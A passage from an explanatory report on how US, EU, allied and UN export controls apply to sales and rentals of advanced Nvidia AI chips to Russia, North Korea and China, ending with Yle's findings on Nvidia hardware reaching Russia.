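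By then BIS had also reorganized the sanctions, though this made no practical difference for advanced AI chips. Until June 2024, an exporter had to check one section of the EAR for industrial goods, another for luxury goods and a third for most other items. A BIS rule that month combined them in section 746.8. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *New BIS Export Controls Target Russian and Belarusian Industrial Sectors*, describes the result as a single embargo provision. BakerHostetler points out that the merger itself left the license requirements unchanged, though the same rule extended the controls to more goods and, from September, to some business and design software.

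The July 2026 text of section 746.8 lists no amendment after November 2024. In the most notable easing that BakerHostetler records for 2025, BIS allowed companies to service eight planes of Belarus's national airline, Belavia, and to supply simpler parts for them. The permission did not cover exports to Russia.

### Why the UN has no embargo on Russia

Russia is one of the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a "no" vote from any of them blocks a measure. UN News' *Russia blocks Security Council action on Ukraine* (2022) reports that on the second day of the invasion, eleven of the fifteen members voted for a draft resolution demanding that Russia withdraw its troops. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and the draft failed because Russia voted against it.

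That draft condemned the invasion, demanded a withdrawal and called for humanitarian access, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Ending Ukraine Crisis*, but it did not propose an arms embargo. If Russia vetoed those terms, it would certainly veto a ban on its own imports of weapons or chips.

Norway's ambassador argued that Russia should have abstained because it was a party to the dispute. The UN Charter does require this in votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes under Chapter VI, but the Security Council imposes sanctions under Chapter VII, where a party to a conflict keeps its vote. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend sanctions. China is also a permanent member of the Security Council, so it could veto an embargo on itself.

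### National laws in place of a UN embargo

Without a UN embargo, each government decides whether to restrict exports to Russia. The European Union imposed restrictions on July 31, 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and a missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine. Council Decision 2014/512/CFSP banned arms sales to Russia. Regulation 833/2014, adopted the same day, at first banned exports of dual-use goods only to military users or for military purposes.

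The day after the 2022 invasion, the EU extended the dual-use ban to civilian buyers. It also added a list of less sensitive goods, including many chips and computers, that could strengthen Russia's armed forces or technology. EU law is more direct than the American rules because it prohibits these sales outright, with exemptions for purposes such as medical use. It binds EU citizens and companies wherever they are, and anyone doing business within the EU, regardless of where the chip comes from.

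The EU later tried to restrict buyers outside its borders through contracts. Since March 2024, European companies selling certain sensitive goods, including integrated circuits, to most other countries have had to forbid the buyer by contract to reexport them to Russia. The seller can bring a claim against a buyer who breaks this term, but only if it finds out about the reexport.

Other allies acted within weeks of the invasion:

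- The United Kingdom banned exports of dual-use goods and of "critical-industry" goods, including microelectronics, from March 1, 2022.
- Japan banned exports of semiconductors, computers and other listed goods from March 18.
- South Korea tightened its controls on strategic goods and in late March began restricting 57 further types of product, including some semiconductors and computers. It later expanded that list to more than a thousand.
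- Taiwan announced its own list of 57 types of high-technology goods in April.

Taiwan's controls matter because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the processors in Nvidia's main AI chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, so the resolutions on North Korea do not formally bind it, but it stopped all trade with North Korea in 2017.

BIS relies on allies' laws to control some exports to Russia. In February 2022 it exempted the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom from its new Russia rules on foreign-made goods because it had determined that they were committed to similar controls. A Dutch manufacturer that wants to sell European-made electronics to Russia must therefore deal mainly with EU law.

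China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India have not joined these sanctions, and none of them has a general ban on selling chips to Russia. Their governments treat UN sanctions as binding, but not sanctions that other countries adopt on their own. Turkey has gone furthest toward cooperating. In March 2023, it began blocking Western-sanctioned goods from passing through its territory to Russia.

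But all four must enforce the UN bans on North Korea. If a trader in Dubai sells an H200 to a buyer in Pyongyang, international law requires the UAE to stop the sale. Selling the same chip to a buyer in Moscow violates American law but probably no Emirati law.

This gap matters more for simple chips than for advanced AI chips. Factories in many countries make simple chips, so Russia has plenty of possible suppliers. The companies that design and make the most advanced AI chips are mostly in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, all of which restrict sales to Russia. Russia's main possible sources of advanced AI chips are therefore resellers in countries outside the sanctions and Chinese companies that design and make their own chips.

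### China, Russia and North Korea compared

The restrictions on North Korea would be the hardest to lift because the UN also restricts exports there. If BIS approved H200s for a North Korean data center, the United States would violate resolution 2397 unless the sanctions committee, which decides by consensus, had agreed to an exemption. No UN resolution bars chip exports to Russia, and BIS could rewrite section 746.8, which restricts them, as quickly as it rewrote the chip rule for China. Allied bans on exports to Russia would remain, although EU members must renew the bloc's trade sanctions unanimously, normally every six months.

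| | China | Russia | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal sources | The AI chip rule, which uses Country Group D:5 | The AI chip rule and section 746.8; EU, UK, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese law | The AI chip rule and sections 746.4 and 742.19; UN resolutions 1718, 2270, 2321 and 2397 |
| Items covered | Advanced AI chips and other sensitive goods; most ordinary electronics are free unless the user or use is restricted | Everything on the Commerce Control List, plus thousands of other goods by customs code | Under US law, everything subject to the EAR except EAR99 food and medicine; under resolution 2397, all goods in customs chapters 84 and 85 |
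| US review policy for an H200 | Case-by-case review for qualifying exports from the United States; otherwise presumption of denial | Policy of denial, with limited exceptions; denial in all cases for foreign-made chips meant for listed military users | General denial for all buyers |
| Who is bound | Anyone handling chips subject to the EAR | Anyone handling chips subject to the EAR, plus people and companies under the allied laws | Anyone handling chips subject to the EAR, plus all 193 UN member states |

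## How do US rules reach a chip made in Taiwan and resold elsewhere?

TSMC makes the H200's processor in Taiwan. A server containing it can go from an Asian factory to a data center in Dubai, and then to Moscow, without entering the United States. BIS can require a license only for items that are "subject to the EAR", so it needs some link between the chip and the United States.

The April 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the links to the United States that make an item subject to the regulations (EAR). These links only establish jurisdiction, and a license is needed only if a separate rule requires one. An H200 chip in Munich is subject to the EAR, but its German owner can normally sell it to a French hospital without a BIS license. Goods that are not subject to the EAR generally need no BIS license, even for export to North Korea.

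### American goods and American parts

Everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, including foreign goods while in transit there, such as a crate of Taiwanese chips that changes planes in Anchorage on its way to Mexico. Goods of American origin stay subject to the EAR wherever they go. A shop in Almaty needs a BIS license to resell a ten-year-old workstation built in Texas to a Russian customer.

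Foreign-made goods can also come under the EAR because of the American parts inside them. BIS ignores small amounts, which it calls *de minimis*, and measures the share by value:

US content share = value of controlled US content ÷ value of the finished product × 100

The limit for most countries is 25%. For Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba it is 10%, according to Shipping Solutions, a company that sells export software.

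American content is "controlled" only if it would need a license to go to the same country on its own, so a product's controlled share can vary by destination. Suppose a Malaysian company builds a $10,000 industrial computer containing $2,000 of simple American-made electronics from the Commerce Control List. If those parts need no license for India, the controlled share for India is zero. For Russia it is 20%, because section 746.8 requires a license for everything on the list, but that is below the 25% limit. The share is also 20% for North Korea, where the limit is 10%, so the computer is subject to the EAR if it is sent there.

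US export rules cover a computer going to North Korea, however small its share of American content, if it exceeds a set speed and contains certain American semiconductors.

The calculation of American content works badly for Nvidia's chips because their American part is mostly the design. BIS's guidelines do not count technology or source code used to design or produce a foreign-made product. A chip designed entirely in California and made by TSMC in Taiwan may therefore have no American content for this purpose, so BIS needed another kind of rule to cover it.

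### How a foreign direct product rule works

A foreign direct product rule applies the EAR to goods based on how a company made them. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), a table of all these rules as of December 2024, defines a direct product as the immediate product of using a technology or software.

US rules can reach a foreign-made chip in two ways. Its maker may have used controlled American technology or software directly, such as a chip-design program, or made the chip in a plant that is itself the product of American technology or software. One essential machine that is such a product is enough, even if it only tests chips, and wherever it was built.

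Most modern chips qualify easily because nearly every advanced chip factory uses machines from three Californian companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and most chip designers use American design software. When BIS wrote the Russia rules in 2022, it expected them to reach a wide range of goods because of the "global dominance" of American software, technology and equipment.

BIS has about a dozen direct product rules, and three matter most for AI chips going to Russia or North Korea. Each has a product test and a test for the destination or buyer, and the rule applies only when both are met.

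| Rule | Product test: American input | Product test: foreign-made item | Destination or buyer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | Technology or software from specified electronics, computer, telecommunications and encryption entries | Advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and related technology | Anywhere in the world |
| Russia/Belarus | Any technology or software on the Commerce Control List | Anything on the Commerce Control List or on two supplementary lists | Russia, Belarus or occupied Crimea, or use in listed equipment made in or bound for those places |
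| Russian military end users | Any technology or software on the Commerce Control List | Any item, however simple | A "footnote 3" organization takes part in the deal, or the item goes into something it makes, buys or orders |

In all three rules the destination or buyer test depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know.

In December 2024, the advanced computing rule's destination test covered only chips going to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except for close partners, and some shipments elsewhere to companies from D:5 countries. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world in January 2025. The November 2026 rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster points out. BIS can now establish that an H200 is subject to the EAR without showing that someone knew where the chip was going.

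The Russia/Belarus rule began on February 24, 2022, and at first covered only Russia. BIS added Belarus in March, in *Imposition of Sanctions Against Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), because Belarus had helped with the invasion. The license requirement applies to shipments to "any destination", so BIS can control products made in stages in several countries. If a Malaysian company sends chips to Vietnam knowing that a factory there will put them into control boards for Russia, the shipment to Vietnam already needs a license.

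BIS estimated in 2022 that the Russia direct product rule would bring in 2,000 extra license applications a year, compared with 350 from its new requirement for goods on the Commerce Control List. BIS therefore seems to have expected most of the affected trade to be in foreign-made goods.

The military rule covers even EAR99 goods, the simple items that BIS does not list individually. BIS uses footnote 3 to mark the Russian and Belarusian military and the organizations that buy for it. If a Kazakh workshop buys Vietnamese-made cables for a radio ordered by a footnote 3 organization in Russia, the cables can be subject to the EAR even though they never go directly to Russia.

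In September 2025 BIS extended the military rule to companies that are at least half owned by listed organizations, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until January 10, 2027. Until then, the rule does not cover a footnote 3 organization's subsidiary just because of who owns it.

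A reseller in Dubai may not know which machines a factory in Taiwan used. BIS provides a model certificate in which a supplier can state that a product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain places or buyers. The certificate is optional, and a reseller that has one must still look into suspicious orders. As of April 2026, the model certificate still used the older, narrower destination test for advanced computing, so a reseller that relied on its wording could underestimate what the rule covers.

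These rules also apply to traders who have never visited the United States and whose own governments permit the sale. BIS officials can investigate and check shipments abroad, but they are supposed to follow local law as far as possible. BIS often has more influence through the supply chain, because it can put a foreign trader on the Entity List, which gives suppliers who want to keep buying American goods a strong reason to stop dealing with that trader.

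### The exclusion for allied countries

The two Russia rules do not require a license for exports from allied countries with similar controls. The regulations call these countries the Global Export Control Coalition. BIS can limit a country's exclusion from the license requirement to certain goods.

The exclusion depends on where the shipment starts. It covers a simple computer module that a Dutch manufacturer ships from Rotterdam to Russia, a shipment EU law already restricts. If a Turkish trader resells the same module from Istanbul to Moscow, the Russia/Belarus rule applies in full because Turkey has not joined the sanctions.

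When they calculate American content, allied exporters can also leave out EAR99 parts and parts that BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, its lowest level of control. Neither exclusion applies to American-made goods or advanced AI chips. The AI chip rule has its own license requirement, so a German reseller who sends an H200 to Moscow without a BIS license violates both EU and American law.

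This arrangement gives allies a reason to pass and enforce their own controls, since their companies then face fewer American ones. But if an ally's control list is shorter than the American one, or its customs service is less thorough, BIS has given up one way of stopping a sale. BIS can reduce that risk by narrowing a country's exclusion.

### North Korea has no country rule

BIS has a direct product rule for Russia and Belarus and another for Iran, but no comparable rule for North Korea. None appears in the December 2024 table or in the regulations as of April 2026, and none of the main changes BIS announced in November 2026 adds one.

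Other US rules still cover goods sent to North Korea. American-made goods remain subject to the EAR there, as do foreign goods with more than 10% controlled American content. The advanced computing rule applies worldwide, so it covers the H200. Direct product rules also cover military and satellite goods, and goods that BIS controls for national security reasons. But a cheap graphics card or office computer usually falls outside those categories.

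Section 746.4 therefore does not apply to a foreign-made product that has little American content and falls under none of the direct product rules, even though the same product may be subject to the EAR when it goes to Russia or Iran.

BIS's *Iran Foreign Direct Product Rule* (2024) carried out a law, signed by President Biden that April, that extended US export controls to certain foreign-made goods sent to Iran. BIS could write a similar rule for North Korea without waiting for Congress. One likely reason it hasn't is that the UN already bans these sales to North Korea, at least on paper, while no such ban exists for Russia.

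An additional American rule would still be useful when a government ignores the UN ban, because BIS could penalize the seller for violating the EAR. It would probably deter few existing sellers, since anyone supplying a North Korean university is already likely to hide the customer. It would have more effect on large manufacturers and distributors, which would have a stronger reason to check their resellers because they want to keep their access to American goods.

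### Four sales, step by step

A distributor in California sells H200s to an online retailer in Shanghai. The chips are in the United States when the shipment starts, so they are subject to the EAR, even though TSMC made their processors in Taiwan. The sale needs a license because the H200 is an advanced AI chip and China is in Country Group D:5.

If the distributor supplies the required certifications, BIS reviews the application case by case. The distributor must also describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer will prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. BIS may approve the license if the buyer is not a military user or otherwise restricted. If a distributor in Singapore offered the same chips, they would also be subject to the EAR under the advanced computing rule, but BIS would start from a presumption of denial because the chips would not be coming from the United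 States.

A company in Dubai wants to resell a server with eight H200s to a Moscow bank. The advanced computing rule makes the server subject to the EAR wherever it is. The Russia/Belarus rule can also apply. BIS told exporters in *Frequently Asked Questions Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022) to consider all the direct product rules for foreign-made goods.

The resale needs a license under both the AI chip rule and section 746.8. The UAE is not in the allied group, and joining it would not remove the AI chip requirement. Section 746.8 sets a policy of denial, with no exception that fits an ordinary Russian bank, and the chip rule adds a presumption of denial. BIS would almost certainly refuse the license, and the company would violate American law if it shipped the server without one. If the bank were a footnote 3 organization, section 746.8 would require denial in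 all cases.

A trader in Istanbul sells a foreign-made Jetson Orin Nano module to a robotics company in St Petersburg. The module is too slow for the advanced computing rule. But if it has even a low-level entry on the Commerce Control List, such as 5A992.c for mass-market products with encryption, it meets the Russia/Belarus rule's test for foreign-made items. It would meet the input test if American software or equipment was used to design or produce it, and the shipment to Russia meets the destination test.

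The trader therefore needs a license under section 746.8, and BIS would normally refuse it under a policy of denial. The milder review for subsidiaries of partner-country companies does not apply to a Russian robotics company.

Section 746.8 in the eCFR, however, exempts 5A992.c goods that have gone through BIS's encryption classification process if they are going to certain civilian companies in Russia. These include wholly owned subsidiaries of companies from partner countries, such as Turkey. A Turkish appliance maker could send the module to its own Russian factory without a license under this section, as long as no other restriction applied.

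Suppose a trader in the Chinese border city of Dandong sells a ten-year-old Nvidia gaming card to a university in Pyongyang. TSMC made the processor in Taiwan, a Chinese company assembled the card, and the card has never been in the United States. The advanced computing rule does not apply because the card's performance is far below the AI chip thresholds, and no country-specific rule covers North Korea.

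The card is still subject to the EAR if controlled American parts, such as memory chips, make up more than 10% of its value. The trader would then need a license under section 746.4, and BIS would generally refuse it if the card counted as one of the computing items restricted for North Korea. If the share is 10% or less, the card is probably outside the EAR, in which case the trader needs no BIS license.

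The sale is still illegal under UN resolution 2397, but the Chinese government is responsible for stopping it. The Treasury Department might also have a case if an American took part or the university paid in dollars through an American bank.

### When chip speed matters

Chip speed matters a lot for a sale to China but much less for a sale to Russia. If the H200s in the Moscow case were replaced with chips just below the thresholds, the AI chip rule would no longer apply, but section 746.8 and its policy of denial still would. A slower chip therefore helps a Russian buyer little unless the buyer is a company that qualifies for an exemption.

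Almost every product subject to the EAR needs a license for North Korea, whether or not it meets the thresholds. But the thresholds can determine whether a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR at all. An H200 made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR because the advanced computing rule covers it. An old gaming card from the same factory may not be, so BIS can have less authority over the card, although the UN bans sending either one to North Korea.

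For Russia, the gaps in American jurisdiction are smaller. They include foreign-made EAR99 goods that are on neither supplementary list, have little American content and are going to ordinary civilian buyers. A chip designed and made without any American technology, software or equipment would also fall outside the direct product rules, though few advanced chips are made that way today. But no UN ban covers these goods, so a Chinese trader who sells one to a civilian buyer in Moscow might not be breaking any law.

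## Do the bans cover companies abroad and rented computing power?

A Russian company that cannot have H200s shipped to Moscow might try to buy them through a subsidiary in another country or rent time on someone else's H200s over the internet. BIS has restricted sales to such subsidiaries since November 2023, but it began restricting chips for large-scale rentals only in November 2026.

### Subsidiaries in other countries

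Under the headquarters rule, an advanced AI chip needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the buyer operates.

Suppose a Moscow software company owns a subsidiary in Dubai, which orders eight H200s for a server room there. The UAE is in Country Group D:4, so selling H200s to any buyer in Dubai normally requires a license. A sale to an Emirati company has a reasonable chance of approval, since the United States has approved large chip sales to the UAE, but a sale to the subsidiary faces a presumption of denial because its parent is in Moscow. The parent would matter even more if the subsidiary were in Germany, because it would need a license for H200s that a German company can normally buy without one.

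The rule covers only advanced AI chips. Section 746.8, the broad restriction on Russia, applies to goods sent to Russia or transferred within it. The Dubai subsidiary can therefore usually buy ordinary office servers for its own use, unless the seller has reason to know that they will end up in Russia or that the buyer is a military or listed user.

When BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters became unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the doubt concerned the faster class of chips, which includes the H200, in countries where these chips had not needed a license before 2025. It affected a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, for example, but not one in Dubai. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the headquarters rule still applied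 everywhere outside the United States, and the November 2026 rule kept it.

Some companies may have installed chips before BIS answered, believing they needed no license. The guidance lets "bona fide" data-center operators who otherwise comply with the EAR continue to use, store, service and dispose of their chips until BIS says otherwise. It does not let them buy more without a license. BIS also does not declare past purchases lawful, and it refers companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations.

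### Finding the owner

To apply the headquarters rule, a seller must find out where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, which an order form rarely shows. A Dubai company may belong to a holding company in Cyprus, which belongs to another in the British Virgin Islands, whose shareholders appear in no public register. Those shareholders may be holding the shares for someone else, and the owners can change a month after the sale.

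BIS expects sellers to investigate anyway. In guidance from May 2025, it told them to check who owns a new customer and when it was incorporated, and to treat a refusal to say where its parent company is located as a warning sign.

Even a complete ownership chart may not show whether the headquarters rule applies. The rule refers to the headquarters of a parent company, and the 2026 guidance does not specify how large a stake makes one company another's parent. If a Russian citizen living in Dubai owns a local firm directly, with no Russian company above it, the rule may not apply. The firm would still need a license to send the chips to Russia.

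### Subsidiaries of listed companies

BIS also restricts companies by name, mainly through the Entity List. It has traditionally treated a listed company's subsidiary as a separate business that can buy what its parent cannot.

The "affiliates rule" of September 2025 ended that separation for a few weeks. It covered foreign companies owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by parties on the Entity List, the Military End User List or certain Treasury sanctions lists, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS added the listed owners' stakes together, so a Turkish trading firm would have been covered if two listed Russian companies owned 30% and 25% of it. A covered company faced the strictest conditions that applied to any of its listed owners, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

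The law firm Fenwick notes that the affiliates rule was difficult for businesses without ready access to information about the companies that listed parties own. The rule required sellers to find companies that appeared on no list, which is harder than searching a list of names.

BIS suspended the affiliates rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal with China. The rule will return after January 10, 2027, unless BIS extends the suspension again.

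Although the deal was with China, the suspension also helps Russian companies. Suppose a listed Russian arms maker owns a trading firm in Istanbul that orders Jetson modules. The modules are too slow to fall under the headquarters rule, and section 746.8 does not restrict an ordinary sale that stays in Turkey. The affiliates rule would have required a license because of who owns the firm. While that rule is suspended, the seller generally needs a license only if it has reason to know that the modules are meant for Russia or the listed parent, or that the trading firm is a military user.

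### Why renting a chip is not exporting it

A customer in Moscow who rents an H200 in Malaysia sends data and instructions over the internet and receives the results. The chip stays in Malaysia, which is why BIS did not treat such rentals as exports in its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

BIS has treated software on remote servers similarly. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company that lets foreigners use a commercial program on its American server is not exporting the program, as long as the users cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

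A data center could therefore generally rent chips to customers in countries where it could not have shipped them. The main exceptions under the EAR depended on what the customer intended to do.

### The May 2025 statement on AI training

In a policy statement of May 13, 2025, BIS (2025) warned that training AI models on advanced chips could help military intelligence services and weapons of mass destruction programs in D:5 countries. It described three activities that may need a license if those involved have "knowledge" that the model is for such a use or user:

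- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau
- putting chips that a provider already has to that use, which can count as a "transfer" even if the chips never move
- helping with such training as a US person, whether through a contract, a service or a job

US persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, as well as American companies. An American engineer at a cloud company in Dubai might therefore need a license to help a Russian customer train a model if she had reason to know that it was for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, even if she had never sold or shipped a chip.

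The statement sets no minimum number of chips, so in principle it covers a small training job. But it depends heavily on what the provider knows. A model that transcribes intercepted phone calls looks much like one that transcribes calls to a bank. The customer can claim to be building the second, and a provider that asks the right questions may still believe the false answer.

BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training such models even if they hadn't broken any rules. This may deter a provider that needs a steady supply of Nvidia chips more than a fine would.

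### The November 2026 rule on remote access

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires suppliers to get a license for advanced AI chips if they know the chips are for a data center that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there. The rule does not require proof of a military purpose. BIS reviews applications case by case.

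"Significant" means access to more than 12 million TPP in total. It takes 758 H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, to exceed that threshold. The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed under its exception for small orders. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the White House equated 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips.

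Although much of the discussion has been about Chinese companies, the rule also covers customers headquartered in Russia and North Korea, because both countries are in D:5. In *Серверы за границей, разрешение из Вашингтона* ("Servers abroad, permission from Washington"), an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) wrote that renting powerful servers abroad could become harder for Russian companies, but noted that case-by-case review means the rule is not a complete ban.

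The rule regulates the supply and use of chips, so BIS did not have to redefine renting as an export. It also covers chips that a data center already has. If an operator in Dubai starts serving a large Russian customer a year after buying its H200s, the change of use can require a license, even if the operator took no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster says the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a restricted use.

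Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Otherwise they risk future export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online store.

The treatment of a Russian company now depends on how it tries to get the chips:

| What the company wants | Main US export rule | Review policy |
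|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s delivered to Moscow | The AI chip rule and section 746.8 | Policy of denial, with limited exceptions |
| 1,000 H200s for its Dubai subsidiary | The headquarters rule | Presumption of denial |
| To rent 1,000 H200s from an Emirati provider | The remote-access rule | Case-by-case review |
| To rent eight H200s from a provider with no other D:5 customers | None specific to renting, unless the May 2025 statement applies | No license needed for the rental itself |

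Oddly, renting 1,000 chips gets a milder review than buying them for the same office, possibly because an independent provider keeps the chips and can cut off the customer. The difference may be smaller in practice. The headquarters rule covers chips "for" a company from a D:5 country, and BIS could argue that chips installed mainly to serve one Russian customer are for that customer. Morrison Foerster says the new rule already contains "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that provided remote access.

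Customers may try to stay below the threshold by renting from several providers. BIS counts "linked" data centers together if they share resources and work as a unit, so training one model across several connected sites could exceed the threshold. Running a finished model is easier to split up, because copies in different data centers can handle separate requests.

The rule also does not cover ordinary data centers in the United States. A chip shipped from California to Virginia has not left the country, so there is no export to license. If the operator in Virginia rents it to a Russian customer, the main restrictions are the limits on US persons and the Treasury's sanctions.

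### Sanctions on cloud services

American sanctions are strictest for North Korea. Executive Order 13722 covers services as well as goods, so an American company cannot rent even one chip to a North Korean customer without authorization. Executive Order 13810 of 2017 also lets the Treasury sanction foreigners who make a significant export of services to North Korea. The UN's ban on machinery and electronics concerns the supply of goods, so it is less clear about rentals. Governments must still prevent technical help with North Korea's weapons programs.

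For Russia, much depends on whether the Treasury has blocked the customer's assets. Americans may not do business with a blocked company, or with one that is at least half owned by blocked parties. This 50% rule is separate from BIS's affiliates rule, and the deal with China did not suspend it. In April 2022, the Treasury blocked Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI models.

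The Treasury bans only some services to unsanctioned Russian companies. Since September 2024 it has barred Americans from providing people in Russia with IT consulting and design, and with cloud services for certain business, design and manufacturing software. The ban's wording does not clearly cover renting bare computing power to an unsanctioned company that trains its own model.

The European Union went further in October 2025 by banning AI and high-performance computing services, including rented graphics chips, for the Russian government and companies established in Russia. A Dutch data center therefore cannot rent eight H200s to a Moscow company, although the American remote-access rule would allow it. A data center in Dubai with no American or European owners or staff is largely outside both sets of sanctions, so the remote-access rule matters most there.

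### Evidence of Russian and North Korean rentals

The best-known cases of remote access involve Chinese customers, and there is much less public evidence about Russian and North Korean ones. Antipov reports the views of two Russians who follow the market. Nikita Tsaplin, the head of the hosting company RUVDS, thinks providers may decide that revenue from restricted customers is not worth the risk of losing access to new Nvidia and AMD chips. The analyst Alexey Boyko expects renting abroad to become harder and more expensive but thinks ways around the rules will probably remain. Their comments suggest that Russian companies rent servers abroad, but neither man identifies a customer or shows that one used restricted chips.

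Hackers from both countries have used American AI services. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that they had closed accounts linked to Russian military intelligence and to a North Korean hacking group. Such users reach advanced chips remotely, but only to send questions to a finished model, which takes very little computing power. These cases are not evidence that either country has rented hundreds of chips to train a new model.

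The lack of public cases is weak evidence that such rentals are rare. Until November 2026, a foreign data center that rented chips to an ordinary Russian company usually broke no American export rule, so prosecutors had no reason to bring a case that would have made the rental public.

### Should renting count as exporting?

The main argument for treating remote access as an export is that renting chips gives the customer much the same benefit as owning them. An institute in Moscow that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can download the model and run it at home. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The same rule also made finished models easier to move by removing the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

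But renting gives the customer less control than buying. Once a chip is in Moscow, the United States has little chance of getting it back, while a provider can end a rental within minutes. The provider can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and may notice a sudden change in use. These safeguards are much weaker if the provider is careless or secretly works for the customer.

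BIS may also lack the legal authority to regulate rented computing power. The Export Control Reform Act gives it power over exports, reexports and transfers of "items", and an hour of computing time is not obviously an item. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The November rule avoids much of this problem because it regulates the chips themselves. The objection is stronger against the rule's requirement that some operators get a license for chips they already have, since only the customer changes.

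Enforcement would be difficult under any definition. Tsaplin says a provider can identify its direct customer and monitor the type of work, but finding the final owner is much harder. A Russian company could rent through a firm in Kazakhstan, which could rent through another in Singapore. BIS tries to make other governments help with enforcement by warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

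If every remote use counted as an export, a company could need a license to let a student in Moscow ask its chatbot to check an essay. The threshold of 12 million TPP avoids this, but it suits a rule about training large models better than one about Russian or North Korean military needs. A team could train a target-recognition model for drones on a few rented chips. In January 2025, BIS considered even small numbers of chips dangerous in D:5 countries.

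A lower threshold for Russia and North Korea would address that concern better. The commercial case for renting to them is weak, since neither is a large market for American chips. The burden would fall mostly on data centers, which would have to investigate many more small customers, including those who rent a single chip for an afternoon.

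## How do Nvidia chips still reach Russia, and how much do they matter?

Russian companies have also kept buying Nvidia hardware outright, with purchases of at least $108 million since February 2022, according to an investigation that the Finnish public broadcaster Yle published on December 5, 2026. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and BIS would normally refuse a license to anyone else who applied under section 746.8. The $108 million includes data-center hardware, gaming cards and small modules, so its importance depends on which products the companies bought.

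### What Yle found

Yle's investigative team, MOT, examined customs records from February 2022 onward and identified more than 300 companies that had sold Nvidia products to Russian buyers, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). US or EU sanctions already covered most of the products when they shipped. Some of the buyers supply Russia's arms industry directly.

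Most of the sellers are Chinese companies, according to *Yle* (2026), a Russian-language summary on the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il. Others operated from the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Serbia, and at least one shipment came from Turkey. None of these countries has joined the Western sanctions, so the sales may have been legal there.

Most of the companies appear only once in the records of Nvidia shipments. If 300 companies had shared the $108 million equally, each would have sold $360,000 worth, somewhat more than the price of one server with eight advanced AI chips. A company that appears once may be a front set up for a single deal or an ordinary electronics trader that found one Russian customer. The US or EU has sanctioned nearly 80 of the sellers, but that does little about the chips they had already delivered.

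Two of the companies are Finnish. One of them, Luminor, is a logistics company in Vantaa. It supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, according to nra.lv's *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026), a Latvian account of the investigation. Luminor's chief executive, Gabriel Temin, is charged with violating sanctions, which he denies.

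Records of a separate delivery to Mayak list the other company, Finnlife, as the forwarding agent, which usually arranges transport and handles customs documents. The Nvidia computer equipment itself went from Turkey to Russia. Petryszyn (2026), in *Rosja kupiła sprzęt NVIDII za ponad 100 mln euro mimo sankcji*, adds that Finnlife had worked with Luminor on trade with Russia and that Mayak was already its customer.

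Finnlife's owner denies violating sanctions and wrote in an email that customs authorities in EU countries had cleared all the company's cargo and that the goods were not on any sanctions list. This defense applies better to goods leaving the EU than to a shipment that started in Turkey. It may also be incomplete, because if Mayak is under an EU asset freeze, EU companies are barred from supplying it with almost anything of value, including unlisted goods.

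Nvidia did not answer when Yle asked how its chips keep reaching Russia. In July 2025, the company had told TechSpot that it sold its small Jetson modules to students, developers and startups, and would cut off any distributor it found violating US export controls. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy responded to Yle's findings by urging Nvidia's leaders to keep their components out of Russian weapons.

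### What customs records miss

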